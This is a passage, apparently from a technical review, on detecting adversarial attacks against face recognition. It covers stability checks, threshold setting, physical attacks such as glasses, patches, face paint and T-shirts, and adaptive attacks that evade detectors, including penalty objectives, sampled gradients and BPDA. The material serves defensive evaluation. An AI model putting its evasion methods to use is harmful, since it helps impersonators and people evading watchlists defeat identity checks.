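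The nearest equivalent for a face recognition system is to ask for a new image. If false alarms on two photographs of the same person were independent, the winner's rate would fall from 3.47% to 0.12%. The real improvement would be smaller, because the camera, lighting and face stay the same. Each new image also gives attackers another chance. If each of an attacker's images has an 8.73% chance of passing the detector, there is a 24% chance that at least one of three will pass. Asking for a new photograph therefore works best when the system controls the camera, because the attacker then can't just upload another altered file. Either way, the system needs to limit the number of attempts.

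A human reviewer can't see the faintest perturbations, so they should compare the submitted face with the enrolled one instead of looking for signs of tampering. With the winner's detector, the reviewer would see about 350 false alarms for every real attack, which would make it hard to stay alert.

The right response to a flagged image also depends on the task. Rejecting the image at a passport gate stops an impersonator, but discarding it in a watchlist search leaves the person unmatched, which is what someone evading the search wants. Images flagged in a watchlist search should therefore go to a human reviewer.

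### The cost of extra network runs

A stability check with k transformations needs k + 1 runs of the recogniser for each image instead of one. With N recognisers, it needs N(k + 1) runs. AdvJudge's nine transformations would require 10 runs, and all four of Mekala's sets of 60 copies would require 241. If the detector transforms the image before alignment, the front end also has to run again for every copy.

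For a million images, nine transformations add nine million runs, which would take 25 hours of processor time at an assumed 10 milliseconds each. In a cascade, the challenge winner would examine every image first and pass on only the 34,800 or so that it flagged. The nine transformations would then add about 313,000 runs, or 52 minutes, in addition to one run of the small detector per image.

Under the "either may flag" rule, choosing the order of the stages carefully saves little computation, because nearly all images are clean and a clean image has to pass every stage before the system can accept it.

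### Setting the thresholds

An operator has to set thresholds on the equipment in use. Published match thresholds can be wrong for a different front end, and the same applies to detectors. In Micheletto's experiments, requiring a detector to miss only 1% of fakes cost far more honest users on one fingerprint reader than on the other two, probably because its smaller surface captured fewer of the flaws at the edges of a fake. A practical procedure for faces would be:

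1. Fix the cameras, compression, front end and recogniser.
2. Collect clean photographs through that equipment, including poor ones that the system would normally accept.
3. Divide the people, not the photographs, into separate groups for training, setting thresholds and testing.
4. Decide what share of honest users the whole pipeline may flag, and adjust the thresholds together until it meets that limit.
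5. Run the test group once, and report the missed-attack rate for each kind of attack.
6. Repeat the procedure after any change to the equipment or software.

The training and test groups should contain different people because photographs of one person resemble each other. If Alice appears in both groups, a detector can do well by having learned what her clean photographs look like. An impersonation involves two people, so both must belong to the same group. Panzino and colleagues did this with morphs, training their detectors on 62 of 102 people and using only morphs made from those 62.

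The test should also include attacks designed to withstand the front end's cropping and resizing. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* presents a method that makes attacks less sensitive to these steps and improves their transfer by up to 27%. Without such attacks, the detector may appear more effective than it is because the front end has already weakened the attacks.

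Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many photographs. At a rate of one in 10,000, a set of 100,000 clean images would produce about ten false alarms, and chance could easily make the count seven or thirteen. Several photographs of one person add less information than the same number of photographs of different people.

An overall false-alarm rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose 90% of users have a rate of 0.2% and the other 10% have a rate of 2.5%. The average is 0.43%, the same as the third-placed detector's, but the smaller group is stopped more than twelve times as often. Operators should therefore report false alarms by age, sex, skin tone and image quality. The breakdown by quality can help show whether a group has more false alarms because the camera exposes their faces badly. If so, better lighting would be safer than a looser threshold for poor images, which would give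 attackers a reason to submit them.

### Cleaning an image until it passes

In *Defending Black Box Facial Recognition Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks*, Theagarajan and Bhanu (2020) built a pipeline that tries to repair a suspicious face before rejecting it. The recogniser is a black box that returns only a name. Their extended account, *Privacy Preserving Defense For Black Box Classifiers Against On-Line Adversarial Attacks* (2021), gives the details.

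A separate Bayesian network first estimates its uncertainty about the image. Each of its weights is a range of plausible values instead of a single number. The system draws several sets of weights and measures how much the predictions differ between draws and how undecided each prediction is. If either measure exceeds its threshold, three or four cleaning networks each produce a repaired image, and the system averages the results and measures the uncertainty again. The system rejects a face if either measure is still above its threshold after four rounds.

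Theagarajan and Bhanu set their thresholds using attacked images, whereas the stability checks described earlier use clean ones. They altered images by a single brightness step and set each threshold three standard deviations below the average uncertainty of those images. This catches faint attacks but also flags many clean faces. In a test with attacks of up to about 13 brightness steps, false alarms made up 20.2% of all images and missed attacks 6.9%. If half the images were clean, about 40% of clean images were flagged and about 14% of attacks were missed.

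A false alarm does less harm here because it leads to cleaning instead of rejection. A recogniser trained on 100 celebrities named about 90% of ordinary photographs correctly. An iterated FGSM attack at the same budget reduced its accuracy to 25.8%, and cleaning raised it to 70.4%. The average uncertainty after cleaning was below both thresholds even though nearly 30% of the names were still wrong, so low uncertainty did not guarantee a correct answer.

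The effect of cleaning on honest users remains unclear. Theagarajan and Bhanu report that 547 of 562 "non-adversarial" faces (97.4%) kept the same name after one round. But they define these faces as images that failed to fool the recogniser under attack, and 562 is 25.8% of the 2,177 test images, the same share that the recogniser named correctly under attack. So the 562 were apparently altered photographs that had failed as attacks, rather than untouched photographs.

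The design also exposes a weakness of cascades. The uncertainty network decides whether an image is cleaned, so an attacker who gets past it avoids every later defence. In a test on small general photographs, an attacker who knew nothing about the defence took 34 to 38 hours to produce 50 successful attacks, while one who knew the uncertainty network took only 10 to 17 minutes. Cleaning every image at least once raised the latter time to between 31 and 34 hours. An attacker who knew all the parts needed less than eight minutes.

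## Attacks that stay stable when the image is transformed

A stability check catches perturbations that depend on exact pixel values. Attacks that do not depend on them can pass the check even if the attacker does not know about it. The clearest examples are objects that people wear in front of a camera. The object looks slightly different in each video frame as the wearer's head turns, the light changes and the wearer approaches the camera, so its designer looks for a pattern that works in many frames.

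### What surviving a camera implies

Suppose the designer wants to stop the system matching the wearer to r, the wearer's enrolled photograph. Instead of lowering the similarity score for a single image x′, the designer lowers the average of

s(f(T(x′)), f(r))

over many transformations T, such as changes of angle and light. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes this approach, called expectation over transformation, as standard for physical attacks.

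If the design works, the score stays below the match threshold for the adversarial image x′ and for nearly every transformed version T(x′). A detector's slight blur or rotation is usually milder than the changes the object is designed to withstand. The system therefore returns "no match" for both images, and the metamorphic relation holds.

However, a stable decision does not require a stable embedding. Suppose an impersonator's image and its transformed copy both score at least c against the target, where c is positive. The angle between their embeddings is at most twice the largest angle that either can make with the target's, which guarantees only

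self-similarity ≥ 2c² − 1

The guarantee is 0.62 for c = 0.9, but only −0.90 for Mahmoudifar's match threshold of 0.227, which rules out almost nothing. A robust attack should therefore evade a detector that checks whether the search result changes, but it might still fail a self-similarity check.

### Glasses, patches and phone screens

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) tested printed eyeglass frames, improving on their 2016 attack. Three of the researchers wore the glasses while moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. Four networks, each trained to recognise 10 or 143 people, classified the video frames. On average, the networks failed to name the wearer in 97% of frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 attack. They named all three people correctly without the glasses.

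Impersonation was less reliable. The networks classified the wearer as the chosen target in 68% of video frames on average, but the rate ranged from 3% to 100%, and some wearers had to try several targets.

The researchers also varied the light from the level of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Dodging still succeeded in 96% of video frames and impersonation in 61%. The attacks withstood these changes because the glasses were designed for changing light. For one wearer, dodging succeeded 88% of the time with such glasses and 40% with glasses designed without this feature.

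Sharif and colleagues tested their glasses against a trained detector but not against a stability check, so we can only infer that the glasses would pass one. The inference is stronger for dodging, because the networks misidentified the wearer in nearly every video frame. However, any wrong identity counted as a success, and that identity may have changed between frames.

Patches can work on networks that weren't used to design them. For *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) filmed ten people wearing a printed grey pattern on their foreheads. They walked towards the camera and moved their heads within a range of 15°. ArcFace, whose scores had guided the pattern's design, misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, while FaceNet, which had not been used in the design, did so in 92% to 99%. The researchers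 give no rates for the same people without the patch, so some of FaceNet's errors may have had other causes.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested patterns shown on a phone held near the mouth, using five volunteers. The smoother of two new patterns stopped a commercial face recognition camera from identifying the volunteers in 56% of trials. The other did so in 48%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few volunteers. Patterns from earlier attacks succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials.

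*FACESEC*, which added patterned objects to photographs digitally, gives indirect evidence that such patterns are stable. When one perturbation had to work on 20 images at once, faint noise over the whole picture fooled the five networks 3% to 21% of the time, while a coloured grid on a face mask fooled them 56% to 91% of the time. A pattern that works on 20 images cannot depend much on the exact pixels of any one of them. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) reports that designing patches for simulated changes of head pose makes them more effective on real faces. Neither study tested a stability check.

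### Face paint and make-up

*Adversarial Camouflage* tests stripes and chevrons painted on the face. The researchers photographed 20 people in five poses at two distances and tested ten recognition networks. On average, the networks recognised 99.5% of matching pairs without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the most effective one. The effect was much weaker than in simulation, where the same pattern had reduced the average to 26.2%. With real paint, one version of FaceNet fell to 48.7%, while four other networks stayed above 94%.

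Slightly altering the colour, width or angle of a simulated paint pattern changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for seven networks and by 4.3 points at most. This suggests that the paint would still work after a detector's mild transformations, but the researchers did not test that. Some painted faces may be easier to flag than the glasses, because the paint often moved the similarity score close to the match threshold, where a little blur could change the decision.

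Ordinary make-up also consists mainly of smooth areas of colour, which blur and compression largely preserve. The paper describes an earlier impersonation attack that used lipstick and had to be designed separately for each user. Whether such make-up would pass a stability check can again only be inferred.

### Changes of face shape

An attacker can also move pixels instead of changing their brightness. *Amora* (Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2019) altered image files with smooth distortions derived from artificially generated smiles. It first attacked two networks that identify the person shown. Between the weakest and strongest settings, the success rate rose from 34% to 61% on one network and from 2% to 60% on the other. The weakest setting barely changes the picture, so most of that 34% were probably photographs that the first network would have misidentified anyway.

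Their second experiment is closer to how a passport gate works, because the networks compared faces of people they had not been trained on. At a false-acceptance rate of one in a thousand, the strongest distortion reduced the share of genuine pairs recognised from 93.4% to 64.5% on one network. On the other network, the share fell from 94.7% to at most 82.7%.

Blur can remove fine noise, but a mouth the attacker has widened is still wider after blurring. Face alignment cannot undo the change either. These images should therefore be fairly stable, but Wang and colleagues did not test any detector.

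### Smooth perturbations in image files

There is direct evidence about how well smooth perturbations survive one transformation, JPEG compression. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary gradient attacks with smoothed versions. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) presents a privacy tool that concentrates its perturbation in coarse and medium-sized patterns. The table gives success rates on LFW photographs, and the first two rows were measured on the MobileFace network.

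| Attack | Goal | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | impersonation | 80.5% | 68.5% | 59.5% | 39.5% |
| Iterated FGSM, smoothed | impersonation | 83.2% | 78.2% | 71.3% | 56.1% |
| Coarse and medium patterns | dodging | 96.9% | 96.3% | 95.9% | not reported |

Compression at quality 50 must have reversed at least 26% of the ordinary attack's successes, 14% of the smoothed attack's and 1% of the third attack's. A detector that only checked whether compression changed the decision might catch no more than these percentages. The third attack's figures are not directly comparable with the others because it had a larger perturbation budget and a different goal.

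Smoothing also made the attack slightly more successful without compression, so attackers have a reason to use it even if they expect no detector. Neither paper reports how far compression moved the embeddings, so a self-similarity check might catch more of these images. However, Parlayıcı and colleagues' test of a coarse attack suggests that small shifts would not change many decisions either.

### Other evidence that can reveal these attacks

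A detector that examines only the aligned crop discards everything around the face. This matters most when the image contains no adversarial pattern. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) studied T-shirts printed with a target's face. The wearer hides their own face so that the system detects the printed one. A stability check should be of little use, because the printed face is an ordinary portrait of the target and its embedding should be about as stable as that of any clean photograph.

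The researchers used 1,608 recordings of 100 T-shirts. Three face detection programs detected the printed face in more than 99% of cases. When wearers covered their own faces with their hands, the programs detected the real face only 7.6% of the time on average. In an earlier study by the group, about 99% of attacks matched the target when the T-shirt showed the same picture as the identity document. The best of five existing detectors had an error rate of about 12.5% at the setting where missed attacks and false alarms were equally common.

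Ibsen and colleagues compared the position of the face with that of the body. One program draws a box around the person and another draws a box around each face. A real face is near the top of the person's box, while a face on a T-shirt is much lower. This check separated all the attacks from 152 genuine recordings.

That result needs testing in other settings. Even if the 152 recordings were independent, the true false alarm rate could still be about 2% with none observed, and the recordings came from only 19 people. Each person was filmed from head to waist against a plain wall, and the method assumes that only one person is in view. The method would not detect glasses, paint or a forehead patch, because these are on the real face. The researchers note that someone could also hold the T-shirt up in front of their face.

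Depth cameras help detect some objects. A phone held over the mouth should appear as a flat rectangle, but paint doesn't change the shape of the face. Someone wearing a T-shirt with a printed face can also give it some depth by putting a hand or another object under the print.

Checking several video frames gives the system more chances to recognise the wearer. Indoors, ArcFace misidentified people wearing the forehead patch in as few as 63% of frames. If errors in different frames were independent, it would misidentify someone in ten frames in a row only about 1% of the time. At FaceNet's highest error rates, around 99%, this would happen about 90% of the time. Frames from one video are not independent, and the patch may have prevented the system from recognising some people in almost every frame, so the real benefit of checking several frames is probably smaller.

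Checking several video frames could also expose some impersonations with glasses, because a match that appears in 28% of frames and then disappears is suspicious. The system would have to compare results across frames, since accepting the first match would give the impersonator another chance with each frame.

A detector can also cover one region of the face at a time. Kaznacheev and colleagues found that removing the strip of their patch just above the eyebrows almost eliminated its effect, while trimming the top made little difference. Covering part of an unaltered face would normally lower its match score against the person's enrolled photograph, so if covering that strip raises the score, something there was probably suppressing the match.

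The direction of the change matters because covering the forehead can disrupt recognition by itself. In the same study, a rectangle without a designed pattern stopped 2.3% of LFW pairs from matching on ArcFace, 15.9% on FaceNet and 29.4% on SphereFace. A detector that treated every lost match as an attack would raise many false alarms on FaceNet and SphereFace.

*A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (2023) concerns defending face recognition against patches. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) cites PatchCleanser, a defence for image classifiers with a mathematical guarantee against patches. A defence that works for a small object may fail for a large one. In *FACESEC*, five networks retrained to withstand rectangular patches remained vulnerable to patterned face masks, which fooled four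 of them more than 70% of the time.

### Clean faces that look adversarial

A stability check can also flag photographs that contain no attack. If a mask hides the lower half of a face, the embedding depends on fewer features, so a small change to the eyes may move it further. If the head is turned far to one side, the software has to estimate the position of a hidden eye or mouth corner, and a slight transformation before alignment may then change the crop. These explanations are plausible, but the studies of worn attacks did not measure stability scores for attack-free photographs of masked or turned faces.

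Ordinary variation can still disrupt other parts of the system. In the T-shirt study, the dlib detector found every real face in the normal pose but missed 5% to 11% of those that were turned or tilted. It missed 8% of masked faces, and its average confidence in the real faces fell from 0.60 to 0.17. MTCNN and RetinaFace still found at least 99% of faces in all these conditions, so the choice of detector affects how often the problem arises.

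Harmless face paint, such as the random pattern in *Adversarial Camouflage*, also caused some genuine pairs to fail. It probably left other pairs so close to the threshold that a detector's small transformation could change the decision.

The effect of low resolution is harder to predict. A small face that the front end has enlarged contains little fine detail, so a blur changes it less than it changes a sharp face. However, the network may react more strongly to each change because it has less information to work with. The same applies to photographs that are already blurred.

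To find out how often clean faces fail the stability check, a tester could photograph the same people at several distances and angles, with and without masks, and record the scores for each condition. At a passport gate, the system could then reject poor photographs before the check and ask for better ones. A watchlist camera can't ask for better photographs because the people it films do not stop and pose, and many of their faces will be small, blurred or half-turned.

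## Attackers who know how the detector works

Printed glasses and smooth perturbations may pass a stability check even though they weren't designed to. An attacker who knows about the check can deliberately design an attack to be stable. Mekala and colleagues tested their 2019 detector only on attacks computed against the classifier. It is unclear whether anyone has tested it, or its two successors for faces, on adaptive attacks.

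### Fooling the recogniser and the detector together

An ordinary attack on a photograph only has to raise L(x′), the altered photograph's similarity to the target or, for dodging, the negative of its similarity to the attacker's own enrolled photograph. An adaptive attack also has to satisfy the detector. Write S(x′) for the stability score, averaged over the detector's transformations T:

S(x′) = average of 1 − s(f(x′), f(T(x′)))

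The detector flags an image when S exceeds a threshold t, which its designer sets from clean photographs. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise L(x′), subject to S(x′) ≤ t and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

PGD's projection step enforces the budget ε. No equally simple step brings an image back below a stability threshold, so attackers usually replace that condition with a penalty:

maximise L(x′) − λ · max(0, S(x′) − t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

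The penalty is zero while the stability score stays in the clean range. The attacker tries several values of the weight λ because if it is too small, the image fools the recogniser but triggers the detector, and if it is too large, the image barely changes and doesn't fool the recogniser. The same form also covers trained detectors, where S is the probability of attack, and pipelines of several detectors, where the attacker adds one penalty for each.

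An impersonator who can change an image without limit can always succeed by turning it into a genuine photograph of the target, which matches and is as stable as any other clean photograph. A stability check can therefore stop an adaptive attacker only if no image within the allowed amount of change both matches the target and passes the check, or if the attacker can't find one. Tests on attacks that ignore the detector can't show that either condition holds, because those attacks don't search for such an image.

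### Why random or non-differentiable transformations do not prevent this

Designers have tried to make the detector's part of the attacker's objective hard to optimise by choosing transformations at random or using filters with no useful gradient. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025), a paper on a filtering defence, describes general methods that attackers use against both.

Suppose the detector rotates each image by a random angle. The attacker doesn't know the angle in advance but can lower the average stability score over all the angles the detector might use. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from K random transformations:

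∇S(x′) ≈ (∇S₁(x′) + … + ∇S_K(x′)) / K

The sampling error is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of samples, so quadrupling the samples halves the error. An attacker who averages over sampled angles needs to know only their range, whereas the attack that defeated Tian and colleagues' randomised detector used the exact angles. Randomness still forces the attacker to do more computation and find a perturbation that works for many transformations at once.

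Some filters round pixel values, for example by reducing the colour depth. A small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction. But the rounded value is always close to the original, so the attacker can run the real filter when computing the score and treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), also works for JPEG compression, since a compressed picture looks much like the original. The resulting gradient is inexact, but it only has to point in a useful direction often enough, and the attacker can check each result against the real detector.

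An attacker can also work without gradients by making random changes and keeping those that improve the true score. This is usually slower, but a filter with no gradient offers no special protection against it.

### Defences that later attacks defeated

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors proposed in seven papers within about a year. They broke all ten, with and without access to the detectors' internals. Many of the detectors also missed attacks that were not designed to evade them. The designers had assumed that their detectors picked up intrinsic differences between adversarial and natural images, but Carlini and Wagner concluded that those differences were not intrinsic.

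*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports that attacking with the most obvious objective often made a defence look much stronger than it was. A failed attack may therefore mean only that the tester optimised the wrong quantity.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He et al., 2017) reports that combined detectors were not significantly harder to defeat than their parts. One target was feature squeezing, Xu et al.'s method of comparing a network's outputs before and after simple filters. With only small changes to the images, the attacks defeated the individual filters, the combined detector and a separate ensemble of other detectors. Two detectors in a face recognition pipeline that miss different ordinary attacks can still both miss an image designed to pass them.

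*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is completely specified. The attacker may use everything known about the defence, within the stated limits. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may respond to the new version.

By 2020, papers proposing new defences commonly included adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen such defences from three leading machine learning conferences and defeated all of them. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so they argue that adaptive testing can't be automated. They chose the defences to illustrate a range of approaches, so the result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general. It shows that surviving an adaptive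 attack in the original paper is weak evidence for a defence until someone has examined the attack.

Carlini complains in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* that some newer papers repeat a flaw already known in 2018. Their methods mainly make gradient descent harder, although the papers argue at length that this is not why they work.

### AmI, a detector built for faces

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, designed AmI, a detector specifically for face recognition. They reasoned that a network should recognise a person from features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. An adversarial image leaves these almost unchanged, so the wrong answer must depend on something else. AmI strengthens the parts of the network that respond to facial features, weakens the rest, and checks whether the answer stays the same.

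They worked with VGG-Face, which assigns each photograph to one of a fixed set of people. To find the neurons that respond to noses, they made two kinds of edited image:

1. They replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and kept the neurons whose values changed by more than the median for their layer.
2. They pasted the original nose onto other people's faces, and kept the neurons whose values changed by no more than the median.
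3. They selected the neurons that passed both tests, which they call witnesses, using ten photographs and a majority vote.

They did the same for the mouth and each eye. No layer had more than 19 witnesses for any one feature, although layers contain between 64 and 4,096 neurons. AmI then runs a second copy of the network. In this copy, it reduces unusually high values outside the witness group and multiplies each witness's value by

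2.15 − exp(−z / β)

where z measures how far the value lies above the minimum, in standard deviations, and β is a setting that Tao and colleagues put at 60. AmI flags the image if the two copies name different people. This is a metamorphic relation in which the network changes and the photograph stays the same.

Tao and colleagues made 100 adversarial images for each combination of attack and target. The attacks were patches, glasses, three versions of Carlini–Wagner, FGSM and iterated FGSM, and none was designed to take AmI into account. AmI caught 94% on average, ranging from 85% for glasses to 100% for one Carlini–Wagner attack, but also flagged 9.9% of clean faces. Feature squeezing did worse on the same network, catching 55% of attacks and flagging 23.3% of clean faces.

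*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI is not robust. The attack picked a wrong person at random, altered the photograph until the original network identified it as that person with high confidence, and then checked whether AmI's second copy gave the same identification. If it did not, the attack tried another person. This succeeded for every photograph, with a median of 25 attempts and no adaptive objective. The perturbation budget was 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

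These results are compatible with the detection rate that Tao and colleagues reported. If every attempt had the same chance p of evading AmI, a median of 25 attempts would mean

(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5, so p ≈ 2.7%

AmI would then have caught about 97% of individual attempts, in line with its published rates for Carlini–Wagner attacks. The attacker discarded those and kept the one that worked. A high detection rate per image offers little protection when the attacker can run the detector in private and try as often as they like.

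Carlini's attack counted any wrong name as a success, so it is closer to dodging than to impersonating a chosen person. Carlini expected an attack aimed at AmI itself to be far more efficient, but did not run one.

### The dispute over AmI's settings

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, tried to reproduce both sets of results. With the published setting of β = 60, AmI caught far fewer attacks than Tao and colleagues had reported. Ma and colleagues recovered the published rates only by choosing a different β for nearly every attack. In the table, "first" means the target was the first person on the network's list, and "next" means the target was the person listed after the correct one.

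| Attack | Published rate | Replication, β = 60 | Replication, tuned β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 97% | 19% | 97% (β = 8) |
| Patch, next | 98% | 40% | 98% (β = 8) |
| Glasses, first | 85% | 36% | 85% (β = 19) |
| Glasses, next | 85% | 44% | 85% (β = 16.5) |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 91% (β = 12) |
| Iterated FGSM | 90% | 61% | 90% (β = 14) |

The operators of a working system can't choose β this way because they don't know which attack is coming. The replication's verdicts on the same images also changed with the operating system and software libraries, which may account for some of the gap.

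Ma and colleagues then used Carlini's code to make 6,705 adversarial images. AmI caught none of them with β = 60 and all of them with β = 5. Ma and colleagues conclude that AmI still works against Carlini's attack if β is changed. That doesn't follow, because the images were made to get past the version with β = 60. Under Athalye and colleagues' rule, the attacker should have been allowed to repeat the search against the version with β = 5.

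They also give no false-alarm rate for β = 5. Lowering β from 60 to 5 raises the multiplier from 1.23 to 1.78 for a witness whose value lies five standard deviations above the minimum. A network distorted this much might disagree with the original on many clean faces too.

Their other objection is that Carlini counted only images that fool both copies in the same way, which are by definition the ones AmI misses. This objection would be fair if Carlini had been estimating how often AmI catches a typical attack. Carlini was testing whether an attacker can find an image that passes, and one such image per photograph is enough to show that.

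### TriScore: an adaptive attack that succeeded

Even a crude attack proves that a defence has a weakness if it succeeds, but a failed attack may show only that the attack was poor. This difference matters when interpreting three tests from 2025 and 2026, none of which used faces.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three warning signs from an image classifier: unusual raw scores, a decision that a small internal change could reverse, and instability under transformation. The third is a stability score like those used in metamorphic detectors. It compares the classifier's probabilities for a picture, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy.

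They designed an adaptive attack to fool the classifier while lowering the combined score. It ran PGD for 40 steps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs for each of four networks, with a perturbation budget of 4 brightness levels. The table gives the share of images that fooled the classifier and passed the detector, with the detector's threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. Each column uses a different weight λ on evading the detector, and at λ = 0 the attack ignores the detector.

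| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

Swin-T is the most informative case because the detector stopped most attacks when the attacker ignored it, but almost none when the attacker gave moderate weight to evading it. A tester who tried only λ = 2 would have reported that about 70% of adaptive attacks failed.

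On photographs that each classifier had originally labelled correctly, the attack at its best weight fooled the classifier at least 99.7% of the time and evaded the detector 85% to 99% of the time. It ran once per image, without restarts, so a more persistent attacker could probably do better. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to attackers who know about it.

Even against ten attacks that were not designed to evade it, the detector's average AUC was only 0.62 to 0.72, depending on the network. TriScore required the attacker to keep three different scores low at once, and that did not stop the attack. A better stability check might be harder to evade, but this result gives little reason to expect a single stability score to stop the attack.

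### DRIFT: a defence that partly held

Guesmi and Shafique's DRIFT is a filter in front of the classifier, not a detector. It passes each image through one of four small networks, chosen at random. Training pushes the networks' gradients in different directions, so that averaging them gives an attacker an unclear signal. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs classified correctly under a PGD attack that can change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness steps, as a range across four classifiers.

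| Defence | No attack | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 50 | 45–81% | 19–41% | 0% |
| Several random transformations (BaRT) | 51–74% | 23–31% | 5–11% |
| DRIFT, averaged and approximate gradients | 80–85% | 75–77% | 54–64% |
| DRIFT, averaged gradients only | 80–85% | 75–77% | 48–57% |

The JPEG result is conclusive because the attack completely defeated the defense. It matters for face recognition because JPEG compression was the best filter in Mahmoudifar's test, where the attacker did not account for it. The result doesn't directly show that a JPEG-based detector would fail, because a detector can compare the image before and after compression. An attacker would then have to fool the classifier on both versions or keep the change between them small.

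DRIFT's own figure of about 60% is less certain. The attack that used approximate gradients did worse than the one that only averaged. DRIFT's filters are differentiable, so approximating their gradients loses useful information. The lower row is therefore the better estimate.

That estimate came from only five random samples per step. When Guesmi and Shafique increased the number on one classifier, accuracy fell from 57.6% with 5 samples to 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. It was still falling at 20, though more slowly. Because there are only four filters, an attacker could also compute the exact average from four gradients and avoid sampling error. DRIFT still performed better than JPEG or BaRT, but 60% is not a reliable estimate of the share of images it can protect.

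### Multi-task consistency: a stand-in for the real objective

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare the outputs of two networks on the same street scene. One network draws boxes around objects, and the other traces their outlines. The detector counts the objects, M, that have the same place and label in both outputs. If the outputs contain N₁ and N₂ objects, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of M/N₁ and M/N₂, and a low score suggests an attack.

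With the best pair of networks, the detector reached an AUC of 0.999 against PGD attacks on one network at a time. Chen and colleagues then attacked both networks and added a term that rewarded agreement between them. The average consistency score rose to 0.52, compared with 0.1 or less for attacks on one network and 0.91 for clean images. Against the strongest version of this attack, the detector's AUC was still 0.95.

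The attack raised the similarity between the two networks' preliminary proposals, before either network had discarded duplicates and chosen its final objects, rather than optimising the score that the detector uses. The AUC fell steadily as the attacker gave this term more weight, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better objective is possible. So 0.95 is more likely an upper limit on the detector's performance than an estimate of it.

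The attacker's goal was also unusually destructive, since the attack ruined nearly all the output of both networks. An attacker who wanted to hide one pedestrian could leave everything else alone. If both networks missed that pedestrian and agreed on the other objects, the consistency score would be perfect. For faces, the corresponding test would be an impersonation that barely crosses the match threshold, because it disturbs the system less than one that pushes the match score as high as possible.

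### Robust detection implies robust recognition at half the distance

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Suppose a classifier and a detector work together. Call them robust for a photograph x at distance ε if two things hold:

- the detector passes x, and the classifier labels it correctly
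- every image within ε of x either gets the correct label or triggers the detector

One can turn such a pair into a classifier that needs no separate detector and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an image x̂ that someone may have altered by up to ε/2, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector passes, and returns the original classifier's label for it.

The original photograph x lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector passes it, so the search always finds some image x*. The distance from x to x* is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x*, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Since x* is within ε of x and the detector passed it, the label of x* must be correct by the second condition.

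The new classifier exists mathematically, but it relies on a search too large to run. Even if each of the 76,800 values in a small face crop could only stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, the search would cover 3⁷⁶⁸⁰⁰ candidates. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical robust detector.

If a detector reliably handles perturbations of 8 brightness steps, then a classifier robust at 4 steps exists. This implication can be used to check published claims. If the implied classifier is far more robust than any yet built, the detector is more likely to have been poorly tested than to be a breakthrough. Tramèr applied this check to published detectors and found that most of their claims implied robustness well beyond the state of the art.

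The theorem concerns classifiers with a fixed list of labels, but the proof uses the labels only to determine whether an answer is right. In one-to-one face comparison, "match" and "no match" are right or wrong for each pair of photographs, so the argument also applies there if the enrolled photograph r stays fixed. Mahmoudifar's undefended system decided only 34% of pairs correctly under PGD at about 1.3 brightness steps. A detector that made the system robust for nearly all pairs at 2.6 steps would imply that there is a matcher that gets nearly all of them right at 1.3 steps.

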